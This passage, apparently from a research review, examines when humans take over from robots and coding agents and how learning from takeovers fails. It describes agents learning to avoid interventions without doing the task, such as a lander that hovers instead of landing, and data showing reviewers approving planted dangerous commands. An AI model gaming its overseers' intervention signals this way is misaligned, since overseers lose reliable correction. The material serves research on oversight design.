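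In the last part of the experiment, participants supervised teams of robots that failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time. The robots swerved either at the last safe moment, at the boundary fitted to the participant supervising them, or well before the obstacle.

| When the robots swerved | Needless takeovers per trial | Predicted, relative to the last safe moment | Observed, relative to the last safe moment |
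|---|---|---|---|
| At the last safe moment | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| At the participant's own boundary | 7.31 | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Well before the obstacle | 4.68 | 29% | 37.3% |

A threshold fitted in one situation thus predicted needless takeovers fairly well in another. This is good evidence that people take over when perceived safety falls below a threshold, at least where they can tell most of what matters from the robot's position and direction.

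The study by McPherson and colleagues is weaker evidence for fitting the threshold to each person. The fitted boundaries varied. Three people's were close to the last safe moment, three were close to the cautious setting, and five had a different shape, with early, gradual turns. But using the same cautious setting for everyone prevented at least as many needless takeovers as the fitted boundaries did. The study also excluded anyone whose fitted boundary would have let a robot go past the last safe moment, so the results do not describe people who step in too late.

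### Testing MILE's formula on people

MILE also uses what the operator expects the robot to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested its formula with ten participants, who supervised a real robot arm as it tried to fit an octagonal block through a hole. Participants first watched three attempts to learn what the robot could do. They could then take over whenever they liked, with no instructions about how often, and were in control 30% to 40% of the time.

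MILE predicted the takeovers better than a model that always predicted no takeover, and better than a neural network trained on data from earlier rounds. The first model is easy to beat, since it would be wrong 30% to 40% of the time. The comparison with the network is more informative. Each participant provided only five to ten attempts per experiment, so the network had little to learn from, and MILE's built-in assumptions evidently made up for some of the missing data.

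The study did not compare MILE with a model that uses the robot's recent history, so it cannot show whether the present state is enough to predict interventions. Showing participants the robot beforehand also helped satisfy MILE's assumption that they know what to expect from it. Operators who are new to a robot, or whose robot has changed since they last saw it, will have less accurate expectations.

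### Places where robots get stuck

Other researchers have looked for the cause of takeovers in the task itself. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, suggest that people take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, a part of the task that demands a precise sequence of actions, and give control back once the robot is through. Inserting a pod into a coffee machine is a bottleneck because a small error makes the pod hit the rim.

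Mandlekar and colleagues based an algorithm on this idea, giving the operator's corrections the same total weight in training as the robot's own behaviour. With one operator, it reached 87.3% success at threading a rod through a ring, compared with 75.3% for HG-DAgger. With three operators, it reached 87.5% on the coffee machine task, compared with 69.6%. But they did not measure where takeovers happened, and giving corrections more weight could help for other reasons, so these results do not confirm the idea.

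People would take over at a bottleneck, such as fitting a part into a hole, whether they judge the robot's current action or its progress over time. A single wrong move there can have serious consequences, so a threshold on the value of the current action would trigger a takeover. A robot that keeps missing the hole also makes no progress. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to see whether people step in at the first miss or after several.

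### Waiting for the robot to recover

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that test, although its robot was exploring tunnels, not learning. The 27 participants watched recordings of a simulated robot in four tunnels and could intervene once in each by giving it a new destination. Everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened, so any difference in timing came from the participants.

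Novices stepped in earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to free itself. One participant with intermediate experience described waiting 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes recovered in that time. This person's decision to step in depended on how long the robot had been stuck, even though its position had not changed, so a model based only on the present state and action cannot represent it.

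The threshold also varied with experience, as it did among the drivers in Sheng and colleagues' simulator. However, Jiang and colleagues had only five experienced participants. Their analysis also treated the 108 missions as independent although each person completed four, which makes the difference between groups look more certain than it is.

Although the novices stepped in earlier, the area the robot explored after their interventions did not differ significantly from what it explored alone. They were still as confident in their decisions as the experts. As in the Q-OIL study, interventions did not always improve performance, and in one tunnel the robot did better by itself than with human help.

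### Programs that respond to stagnation

Newer algorithms model how operators wait before taking over. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models the operator as stepping in when the robot's accumulated error reaches a tolerance threshold, much as drivers do in evidence accumulation models, so an operator with a higher threshold takes over later. This model can therefore attribute a late takeover to tolerance, whereas a model with only a reaction time would treat it as slowness.

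Developers of artificial supervisors have reached a similar design for practical reasons. The June 2026 system *UniIntervene* does not step in just because the current value is low, since a robot passes through brief low points whenever it makes contact with an object, lines it up or adjusts its grip. Its risk score depends instead on how far recent progress has fallen short:

risk = (1 − V) × sum over recent steps of (expected gain in value − actual gain)

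Older steps count for less in the risk calculation. Suppose the expected gain is 0.01 per step and the robot hovers for ten steps. Ignoring the weighting, the risk is 0.06 if V is 0.4 and only 0.01 if V is 0.9, because the factor 1 − V makes the same delay add less risk near the end of the task. A robot that gains 0.01 at every step has a risk of 0 at either value of V.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, adding this supervisor to HIL-SERL reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, while the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. In a separate test on two of the tasks, removing the part that tracks progress over time raised that share from 11.1% to 16.9%.

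Stagnation is therefore a useful signal of when a learning robot needs help, so a human supervisor has good reason to respond to it. But the experiments measured how well the program's interventions worked and did not test whether people would have stepped in at the same moments.

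## When do people step in on web and coding agents?

Agents built on language models now fill in web forms, edit programs and run commands. Supervising one differs from supervising a learning robot because the agent can show an action as text before taking it, so the operator does not always have to guess what comes next. The agent may also work alone for minutes or hours, so the operator can leave and check the result afterwards.

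### Twenty people and a web agent

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with an agent in their own browsers. Their dataset, CowCorpus, has 400 recordings and over 4,200 actions. Each person did ten assigned tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten tasks of their own. The agent, which ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o, highlighted each click or entry before making it. Users could let it proceed, pause it or take over at any time.

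Guo and colleagues count an unbroken run of human actions as one takeover, and describe each user by four measures:

- frequency, the number of takeovers divided by all actions
- intensity, the number of human actions divided by the number of agent actions
- position, how far through the task the human actions come on average
- handback rate, the share of takeovers after which the agent acts again

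For example, a user who performs steps 4, 5, 9 and 10 of a ten-step task takes over twice, for a frequency of 0.2. The intensity is 4/6, or 0.67, the average position is 0.7, and the handback rate is 0.5 because the second takeover lasts to the end.

On assigned tasks, people performed an average of 1.6 out of 8.7 steps, and on their own tasks, 0.9 out of 7.0. These averages imply about 500 human actions, but Guo and colleagues report 1,476, so the overall share of steps people performed is uncertain.

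Some of the reasons people gave for taking over fit the value-threshold rule well. The agent clicked the wrong element, or acted before a necessary earlier step. Others fit less easily:

- The agent kept repeating the same useless action, like the stalled robots in the previous section.
- The agent went against a preference the user had never stated. One example is the brand of toothpaste, which people specified only after seeing the agent choose.
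- The page defeated the agent, for instance with a captcha or a complicated menu.
- The user feared a mistake, especially one they could not undo, and stopped the agent before it made one. People did this particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of errors.

The last reason is evidence against a fixed threshold, because a user could accept a proposed action on the first attempt but not accept the same action on the second. However, the user's estimate of the risk may have changed instead of their threshold, and the recordings cannot show which one changed.

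### Four styles of supervision

Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar cases together.

| Style | Takeovers | Timing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost none | | The agent finishes the task |
| Takeover | Few | Late | The user usually finishes the task |
| Hands-on | Many, with many steps | Fairly late | User and agent alternate |
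| Collaborative | Selective | Earlier | The user hands control back |

The researchers told the algorithm to form four groups, so it would have produced four from any 20 people. But half of the tasks were the same for everyone, so different tasks are unlikely to explain all of the variation. A single threshold for all users would fit these 20 people poorly.

The hands-off users show the problem with the silence assumption, because they may have been satisfied, uninterested in the result or not watching, and the recordings look the same in each case. Users could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so some of the agent's worst runs may be missing from the recordings.

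### Predicting the next takeover

Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would take over. The input was the current web page, the actions so far and the agent's proposed action. The researchers left out the hands-off users, who had no takeovers to predict. The test set had 251 steps, including 37 takeovers.

The table converts their published rates into counts and adds the sensitivity, d', that follows from them.

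| Predictor | Takeovers caught (of 37) | False alarms (of 214) | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts no takeover | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% | 0.4 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 188 | 23.9% | 0.2 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 1.0 |

The headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4% means that training raised two models' accuracy by that many percentage points. Gemma's accuracy was so low before training because it predicted a takeover at nearly every step. After training, it was exactly as accurate as a program that never predicts a takeover, and it missed 29 of the 37 takeovers.

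The training looks more effective when judged by sensitivity (d'). The trained model caught as many takeovers as GPT-4o with fewer than a quarter of the false alarms. Its d' of 1.0 is close to the 0.9 of the progress rule for robot supervisors, although eight correct predictions are too few for a precise estimate. On a score that rewards predicting the exact step, the trained model reached 0.303 out of 1, barely above the 0.293 of Claude 4 Sonnet without training.

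Models trained further on one style generally predicted that style best, which again suggests that thresholds differ between people. The exception was the takeover group, whose data contained only 11 takeovers.

The researchers then put the models into a browser agent that asked for help only when it predicted a takeover. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 users had rated the earlier agent, which asked for confirmation throughout. Since the models miss most takeovers, the higher ratings may be due more to fewer interruptions than to better timing. Comparing the new agent with one that asks equally often but at random moments would help settle this.

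### Approving an action and interrupting a run

A coding agent often asks permission before running a command. It shows the command, waits, and runs it only if the person approves. With automatic approval, the agent keeps going unless the person is watching, notices a problem and interrupts.

A permission prompt works like a takeover request, while an interruption is an unprompted takeover. At a prompt the person judges one action, but during a run they can see whether a series of actions is making progress.

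Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users of its coding agent, Claude Code, turn on full automatic approval and how often they interrupt the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and experienced users did so in about 9%.

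Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A shift toward automatic approval could raise the overall interruption rate even if no one became stricter or more lenient. For example, if people interrupted 1% of turns in manually approved sessions and 21% in automatic ones, and sessions were equally long, raising the automatic share from 20% to 40% would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. A gap that large between the two modes seems unlikely, so the shift probably explains only part of the rise.

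Longer turns would similarly raise the rate of interruptions per turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt led to about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and about twelve when the user was an expert. If each action had a constant 1% chance of being interrupted, a five-action turn would have a 4.9% chance of an interruption and a twelve-action turn 11.4%. Expertise at a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, but the example shows that people can interrupt a larger share of turns without having a lower threshold for stepping in.

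Other explanations concern the users, the tasks and the product:

- The most experienced users selected themselves. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent would have stopped long before.
- Experienced users may take on harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges. The later analysis estimated that the value of the average task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026.
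- Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the change may be people adjusting a setting to what they had wanted all along.

The data are therefore consistent with thresholds that change with experience, but do not establish that they change. They show that the same threshold can produce very different takeover rates, depending on how much the product lets the agent do without asking.

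People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to bad behaviour. Anthropic used its own model to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements.

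### What users say after the agent stops

Independent records show a lower interruption rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns in the Claude Code sessions, and the rate stayed stable over time. Anthropic's figures compare users by experience, not by date, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

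Users objected far more often after the agent had finished than by interrupting it. After 45.7% of turns, their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Since 95.5% of turns ended without an interruption, about 48% of uninterrupted turns (45.7 / 95.5) were followed by a complaint. An algorithm that treated every uninterrupted turn as good enough would contradict the user's next message almost half the time.

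The complaint does not show which of the agent's actions was wrong, some corrections concern small details or wishes the user had not mentioned, and a language model did the labelling. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence against the silence assumption, because users stated their opinion soon after staying silent.

Keeping the agent's work is not clear evidence of approval either. Users committed 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote more than 99% of the code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they and the agent wrote code together. Yet the code from the agent-written sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the code written together. The projects may also have differed, but Baumann and colleagues suggest that the higher acceptance may reflect less scrutiny.

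### Approval fatigue

People who answer many permission prompts may stop reading them, which developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove inattention. If nearly all commands are harmless, a careful reader will approve nearly all of them. In the gauge example from the section on signal detection, where one reading in 1,000 is a fault, the ideal operator leaves more than 99% of readings alone. Users also do not accept everything, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. But rejecting a plan is often a normal part of drafting it. Park and colleagues saw developers send plans back repeatedly until they were satisfied.

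An experiment with planted commands gives better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

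Approval from such a reviewer is very weak evidence that a command is safe. If one command in 100 is dangerous and reviewers never reject safe ones, an approval lowers the probability of danger from 1% to 0.87%. After 50 prompts, an approval lowers it only to 0.95%. An explicit "yes" from these reviewers should be stronger evidence than silence during a run.

The experiment has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each saw one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. As with the vigilance decrement, the falling rate could reflect lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

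Skipping the prompts can be sensible. Suppose reading one properly takes 10 seconds, one command in 10,000 causes damage that takes two hours to repair, and careful reading catches half of those commands. Reading then saves an average of 0.36 seconds of repair time per prompt, and would be worthwhile only if the damage took more than about 56 hours to repair. By this reasoning, people let more actions through unchecked because checking takes more time than it saves, and their threshold would change if either amount did.

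Prompts also give people little to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show commands rather than the effects on files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 80 reports users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

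Many users give permission in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In such sessions, the lack of a rejection does not reflect a decision about the particular action.

On 14 August, Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. The agent now asks for approval less often even if users' trust in it hasn't changed, so automatic approval rates from before and after that date can't be compared as measures of trust.

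### Developers who check afterwards

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Instead, they set limits, agreed on a plan and reviewed the result. During a run, some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as the run taking unusually long. One developer said that redirecting an agent rarely worked, so they stopped it and started again with a better prompt.

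Developers also took shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When they did not know a programming library, some trusted the agent. Like Bainbridge's operators, they could not judge the machine's decision, so not stepping in did not mean they approved of it.

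Developers also adjusted their scrutiny to the project. One read every line of code for a production system, while others let the agent work freely on a prototype. This is consistent with the fixed-threshold assumption, because a fault in a prototype does less harm and the gap in value is smaller. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most delegated small tasks, and monitoring may be more common on longer ones.

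Park and colleagues observed that some developers instructed another agent while the first one worked, and one watched YouTube. After reviewing the result, developers fixed the code by hand when the change was simple or quicker to make themselves. Otherwise, they usually sent the agent new instructions. Some takeovers therefore mark the mistakes that were easiest to correct, while worse mistakes are recorded only as another prompt.

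People may stop checking an agent's work without noticing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study in which 12 people could describe their reduced oversight but might not recognise it as it happened. People who don't step in for this reason haven't decided not to, so a threshold for intervening can't explain why they don't.

*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found no human intervention in 58% of 7,581 code changes that the Copilot agent proposed on GitHub. When developers did step in, they typically went through two rounds with the agent. Developers may have reviewed the other changes carefully or only glanced at them.

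### How much depends on the developer

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The developers' most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Most of these reasons concern how well the agent's work matches the developer's intention, so they fit the value assumption if Q measures what the developer wants.

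Developers also rated how much autonomy they gave the agent in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. A threshold for each person would therefore capture more of the variation than a threshold for each kind of work. The remaining 70.3% comes partly from the same person giving different amounts of autonomy to different work, and partly from measurement error.

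Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference is small enough to be chance, so how carefully a developer reviews code is a poor guide to how closely they checked a command before approving it.

Greater risk was not associated with closer checking either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For six of the seven types of action, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than the others.

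If people compared expected losses, those with more to lose should check more. But some developers may run into more incidents because they approve freely, and the survey relies on volunteers' self-reports, not records of what they did.

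## What does an agent learn wrongly when the assumptions fail?

An agent can learn the right behaviour from a wrong model of its operator, as long as bad actions still lead to more takeovers than good ones. The serious errors make the worse of two actions look better, and each of the five assumptions can fail in a way that causes them.

### A threshold that moves

In the gauge example, the best operator takes over on 75% of faults when one reading in 100 is a fault, and on 31% when one in 1,000 is. If an agent keeps one bad habit while the rest of its behaviour improves, the average penalty for that habit under RLIF's reward of −1 per takeover shrinks from −0.75 to −0.31, although the habit does as much harm as before. RLIF also keeps training on every step it has collected, so it mixes penalties from both periods.

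The mixing can reverse the agent's ranking of two actions. Early in training, the agent might take an action that causes a mild fault, with an average gauge reading of 1 instead of the full fault's 2. With a criterion of 1.34, the operator takes over on 37% of these readings. Later, the agent tries a different action that causes the full fault. The operator's criterion is now 2.50, so the operator takes over on only 31% of readings. The worse action has the smaller average penalty, so the agent will prefer it.

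Memory has a similar effect over a few minutes. If a robot drops a cup with one grip, the operator's trust falls, and they may take over at the first wobble when the robot tries a second, better grip. The algorithm then penalizes the second grip but not the first, because the operator didn't intervene the first time.

Spencer and colleagues varied the threshold at which a simulated expert took over and measured the car's errors after 200 steps of driving. A very strict expert kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, and had to do more of the driving. A very tolerant one gave it almost no corrections. The best threshold lay in between, so an operator who becomes more tolerant may also slow the rest of the training.

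Another experiment used a simulated expert with erratic judgement, a trained network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations in a car-racing game. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned faster at first than DAgger, an older method in which the expert labels every step, but then stopped improving.

When the same step has received both a "bad" and a "good enough" label, Expert Intervention Learning can satisfy both by giving the step a cost exactly at the threshold B, whether the operator objected 99 times out of 100 or only once. A learner that can score each step separately therefore loses the information about how often people objected, which RLIF's averages preserve.

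### Takeovers that come late

Expert Intervention Learning allows for the operator's reaction delay by labelling a fixed window of steps before each takeover as bad. A 15-step window is too short if the car drifts for 40 steps before the operator reacts, but a 40-step window marks 35 sound steps as bad if the operator reacts after five.

Spencer and colleagues report that a badly chosen window gradually makes Expert Intervention Learning perform like HG-DAgger, which ignores timing. Late takeovers can do more damage. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek had people supervise a simulated car on a crowded motorway. The car trained with Expert Intervention Learning crashed or left the road in every test run, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger, and it covered about a quarter of the distance. It was also the fastest of the five cars compared, because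 the algorithm had counted dangerous stretches before late takeovers as good enough. At roundabouts and intersections the two methods failed about equally often, so the damage depends on the task.

Late takeovers also hurt methods that don't use timing. They provide examples of how to recover from a large error, but few of how to avoid one. In a test with a simulated humanoid robot and a simulated expert, HG-DAgger reached an average reward of 4,165 with early takeovers and 3,343 with late ones, given equal amounts of expert data.

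RLIF relies on value learning to assign blame to earlier steps. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tested this in a lunar-landing game with a simulated supervisor who could only stop the run. When the supervisor reacted immediately, an agent trained only to avoid stops succeeded in 62% of runs. With a delay of 4 to 20 steps, the success rate was between 27% and 46%, and with a delay of 32 steps it was 1%.

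A likely reason is that the agent judges an action only by the current state. A lander that made a mistake 32 steps ago and has since recovered can be in the same state as one that flew perfectly, but only the first is about to trigger a stop. The agent has to give both the same average value, so it partly penalizes good flying.

Zhu and colleagues address this by asking operators afterwards how late they took over, on a scale from 1 (at a minor mistake) to 4 (the car had crashed or they could no longer save it). The algorithm treats the answer as the operator's threshold and compares pairs of driving segments. If one segment triggered a takeover at threshold 3 and another passed without one at threshold 2, the first must have accumulated more error, so the algorithm learns to give it a higher cost. If the thresholds are reversed, it draws no conclusion.

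With this method, 34% of motorway runs ended in a crash or off the road. The figure rose to 58% when the researchers replaced the answers with the thresholds they had asked operators to aim for, so the method needs accurate answers. Because operators were given thresholds to aim for, some of their delay was deliberate, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about how people delay naturally.

An agent can also credit the wrong steps for a success. Some robots learn from a label that records only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If a person rescues the attempt, crediting every step with the success reinforces the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) studies how to train robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. It proposes applying the label only to the steps the robot takes after the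 person hands back control. Even these steps may get too much credit, since the person may have left the robot in an easy position.

### When nobody is watching

The algorithms treat a lack of intervention as approval, even when the operator is looking away. Pronovost and colleagues simulated inattention with a supervisor who ignored faults with a fixed probability at each step. On average, this only shrinks the penalty, so an 80% chance of a miss turns −1 into −0.2. The agent trained only to avoid stops succeeded in 66% of runs without misses, 31% with 80% misses, 53% with 95% and 20% with 99%. The decline was uneven, and results varied widely between training runs.

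Inattention does less harm when the supervisor misses each step independently. If they miss 90% of steps and bad behaviour lasts 20 steps, they still have an 88% chance of catching it at least once. Someone who looks at their phone for all 20 steps has no chance. Lapses may also recur at the same point in a task. If the operator stops watching whenever the robot drives back to its charger, the robot is never penalised for driving badly there, and more data will not correct the error.

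### Takeovers for the operator's own reasons

If personal takeovers happened equally often whatever the agent did, they would add the same penalty to every action and leave their ranking unchanged. Takeovers that depend on where the car is can change that ranking. For example, a driver might always leave the motorway at the same exit and take over only when the car is in the lane next to it. An agent that learns from these takeovers can avoid the penalty by staying in the far lane and driving past the exit.

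Luo and colleagues measured what happens when takeovers are unrelated to performance. They trained RLIF agents with a simulated expert that took over either by the value-threshold rule or at random. Scores for the pen task are success percentages, while scores for the other two tasks are scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | Skill of the simulated expert | Value-threshold takeovers | Random takeovers |
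|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen with a robot hand | Average of three levels | 78 | 35 |
| Hopping | Average of three levels | 109 | 91 |
| Walking | Average of three levels | 104 | 67 |
| Walking | About 110 | 109 | 107 |
| Walking | About 70 | 100 | 76 |
| Walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 |

With the strongest expert on the walking task, the reason for the takeovers hardly mattered. Steps under the expert's control mostly have a reward of 0, as do the initial demonstrations, so the agent can probably avoid penalties by acting like the expert. When the expert walks badly, copying them does not help, and most of the useful information is in the timing of the takeovers.

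Random takeovers kept the expert in control for a fixed share of the time, whereas rule-based takeovers became rarer as the agent improved. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from how much the agent practised, not only from when the expert took over. Real takeovers probably fall between random and rule-based. In the road data, for example, two-fifths of takeovers were for turns and lane changes.

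Operators may also take over because they wrongly think the machine is doing badly. Luo and colleagues varied the quality of the value function that the simulated expert used to judge the agent. With the weakest expert on the walking task, the score was 103 with the best value function, 67 with a mediocre one and 34 with a poor one. RLIF's performance therefore depends much more on how well operators judge the agent than on how well they act.

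### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

Even perfectly timed takeovers may give the agent too little information. Pronovost and colleagues explain why geometrically. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps weighted less.

In a simplified case, a lander can only land, hover or crash, and the supervisor takes over only to stop crashes. The takeover rate then equals the policy's share of crashing, so it is zero for any policy that only lands, only hovers or mixes the two. By this measure, a policy that always hovers is as good as one that always lands.

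Real tasks have many more states and actions, so the triangle becomes a many-sided solid. The policies with the fewest takeovers still form one of its faces, which may be as small as a single corner. Pronovost and colleagues call a supervisor informative if all the policies on that face do about equally well at the real task. If the supervisor also stopped the lander for hovering, only the landing corner would remain. A supervisor who is strict near danger and relaxed elsewhere leaves a large face that includes many poor policies.

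In their lunar-landing game, the supervisor stopped the lander when it descended too fast near the ground, and an agent trained on RLIF's objective learned to avoid the ground altogether. When the supervisor instead followed the value-threshold rule, the same objective worked well at a low threshold and worse as the threshold rose.

RLIF's learning algorithm also adds a small bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration. Pronovost and colleagues prove that as the bonus shrinks towards zero, the algorithm picks the most random policy among those that avoid takeovers. In the simplified case, that policy would land half the time and hover the other half.

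Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps the agent close to a prior policy, usually one trained beforehand on demonstrations. The agent maximises the discounted sum of

−(probability of a takeover) − ω × (difference from the prior policy)

where ω (omega) sets how much the difference costs. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the prior lands 70% of the time, hovers 20% and crashes 10%, the closest policy that never crashes lands 7/9 of the time, or 78%, and hovers 22%. An agent that always takes its most likely action, as the agents did in the final tests, would land every time.

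In the lunar-landing tests, RIFT succeeded in at least 99% of runs at every delay up to 64 steps, and in 95% when the supervisor missed 99% of faults. Needless stops did more harm, because they also cut off the rest of the run. The success rate was 92% when 80% of otherwise clean runs ended in a needless stop, and 61% when 99% did.

In another test, the supervisor stopped descents that an expert pilot would have made. RIFT learned to land more slowly than the expert or the prior policy, and to circle back if the first attempt failed. A supervisor who steps in too early, as many did in McPherson and colleagues' study, might similarly teach a robot to be more cautious.

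RIFT depends on a prior that contains information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues prove that whenever several policies avoid takeovers equally well, any rule for choosing among them will be wrong for some tasks. A prior they trained only on takeover penalties succeeded in nearly half of runs, and RIFT barely improved it.

The experiments had no human supervisors, and the simulated supervisor never demonstrated a correction. The usual priors came from copying an optimal policy, which favours RIFT. The original RLIF also trains on the operator's corrections, which could show it how to land, so RLIF's disadvantage may be smaller in practice.

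Designers can also cause the problem. If the algorithm treats a takeover as the end of the task, it counts no reward after that point. Pronovost and colleagues found that an agent trained this way learned to avoid takeovers even when they carried no penalty, and its success rate fell sharply. They recommend that the algorithm still count the value of the state where the run stopped.

### Adding human factors to the models

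Human factors research suggests several quantities that models of the operator could include.

| Quantity | Error it could correct | Use in learning methods so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | Operators take over less as the agent improves | Zhu and colleagues raise the operator's target threshold during training, without estimating the fault rate |
| Effort cost | Operators leave small flaws alone | MILE includes it, with a value set by hand |
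| Trust | Past failures affect the response to present behaviour | MILE learns what the operator expects, but only from the current situation |
| Accumulated evidence | Takeovers come after the mistake | Zhu and colleagues add up errors over recent steps, and GAINS uses the interaction history |
| Detection probability | Nobody notices bad behaviour | RLIF's simulated operator misses faults at a fixed rate |

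The fault rate should be the easiest factor to add, because an agent's success rate is often available during training. For trust, Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest giving the operator in MILE a belief about the robot's actions that is updated with experience by Bayes' rule. Modeling accumulated evidence would also help account for Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding that people respond to a lack of progress, since RLIF penalizes the last step of a stall even if every step was equally unhelpful.

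The algorithm could correct the drifting penalties by dividing each one by the operator's detection rate for full faults at the time. If the operator catches 75% of full faults early in training and 31% later, the corrected penalty for a full fault averages −1 in both periods. The mild fault that drew takeovers 37% of the time averages −0.49, so the agent again prefers it to the full one. Good behaviour averages −0.12 early and −0.02 later.

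Designers cannot get these rates from a takeover log, because it does not record the faults that the operator missed. They could measure the rates by planting faults, as in the experiment that inserted dangerous commands into coding sessions, but they would need to repeat the test as the rates changed. The planted faults would also have to resemble real ones and be few enough that operators did not come to expect more faults than the machine produces.

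Adding quantities to a model helps little if they can't be distinguished using the data. Zhu and colleagues represent a distracted operator as one with a high threshold for taking over. Both kinds of operator would take over late, but a tolerant operator's failure to intervene suggests that the errors were small, while a distracted operator's failure to intervene is no evidence of their size. Recording where the operator looked would separate the two cases, and a button for "I just want control" would identify many personal takeovers.

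### When people should take over

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, combine several of these quantities in a model of what a supervisor should do. They do not test whether people behave this way. Their supervisor switches between working with an AI agent's help and letting the agent work alone. In both modes, each incident makes further incidents more likely for a while:

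incident rate = baseline + sum of the fading effects of past incidents

For example, the baseline rate might be 0.5 incidents per hour, with each incident adding 1 per hour, an effect that halves every 30 minutes. Two incidents in quick succession would raise the rate to 2.5 per hour, and after an hour without another incident it would fall to 1. Checking the agent's work weakens the effect of past incidents but takes effort, and each change of control carries a penalty.

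Yan and colleagues first tested whether incidents cluster in this way. They labelled errors in 163 recorded coding-agent sessions, and a model that used incident history predicted errors in held-out sessions better than one that didn't. Those sessions contained only 52 incidents, and the labels were provisional.

They then trained a supervisor by reinforcement learning in a simulation. When each incident had half its normal effect on later ones, a supervisor who started with the agent working alone spent 0.9% of the time in the human-led mode, compared with 46.4% at the normal effect and 73.6% at one and a half times the normal effect. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut the share from 76.0% to 13.7%. Higher fees for changing control made the supervisor stay longer in whichever mode came first, much as the plant operators tended to keep their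 current mode.

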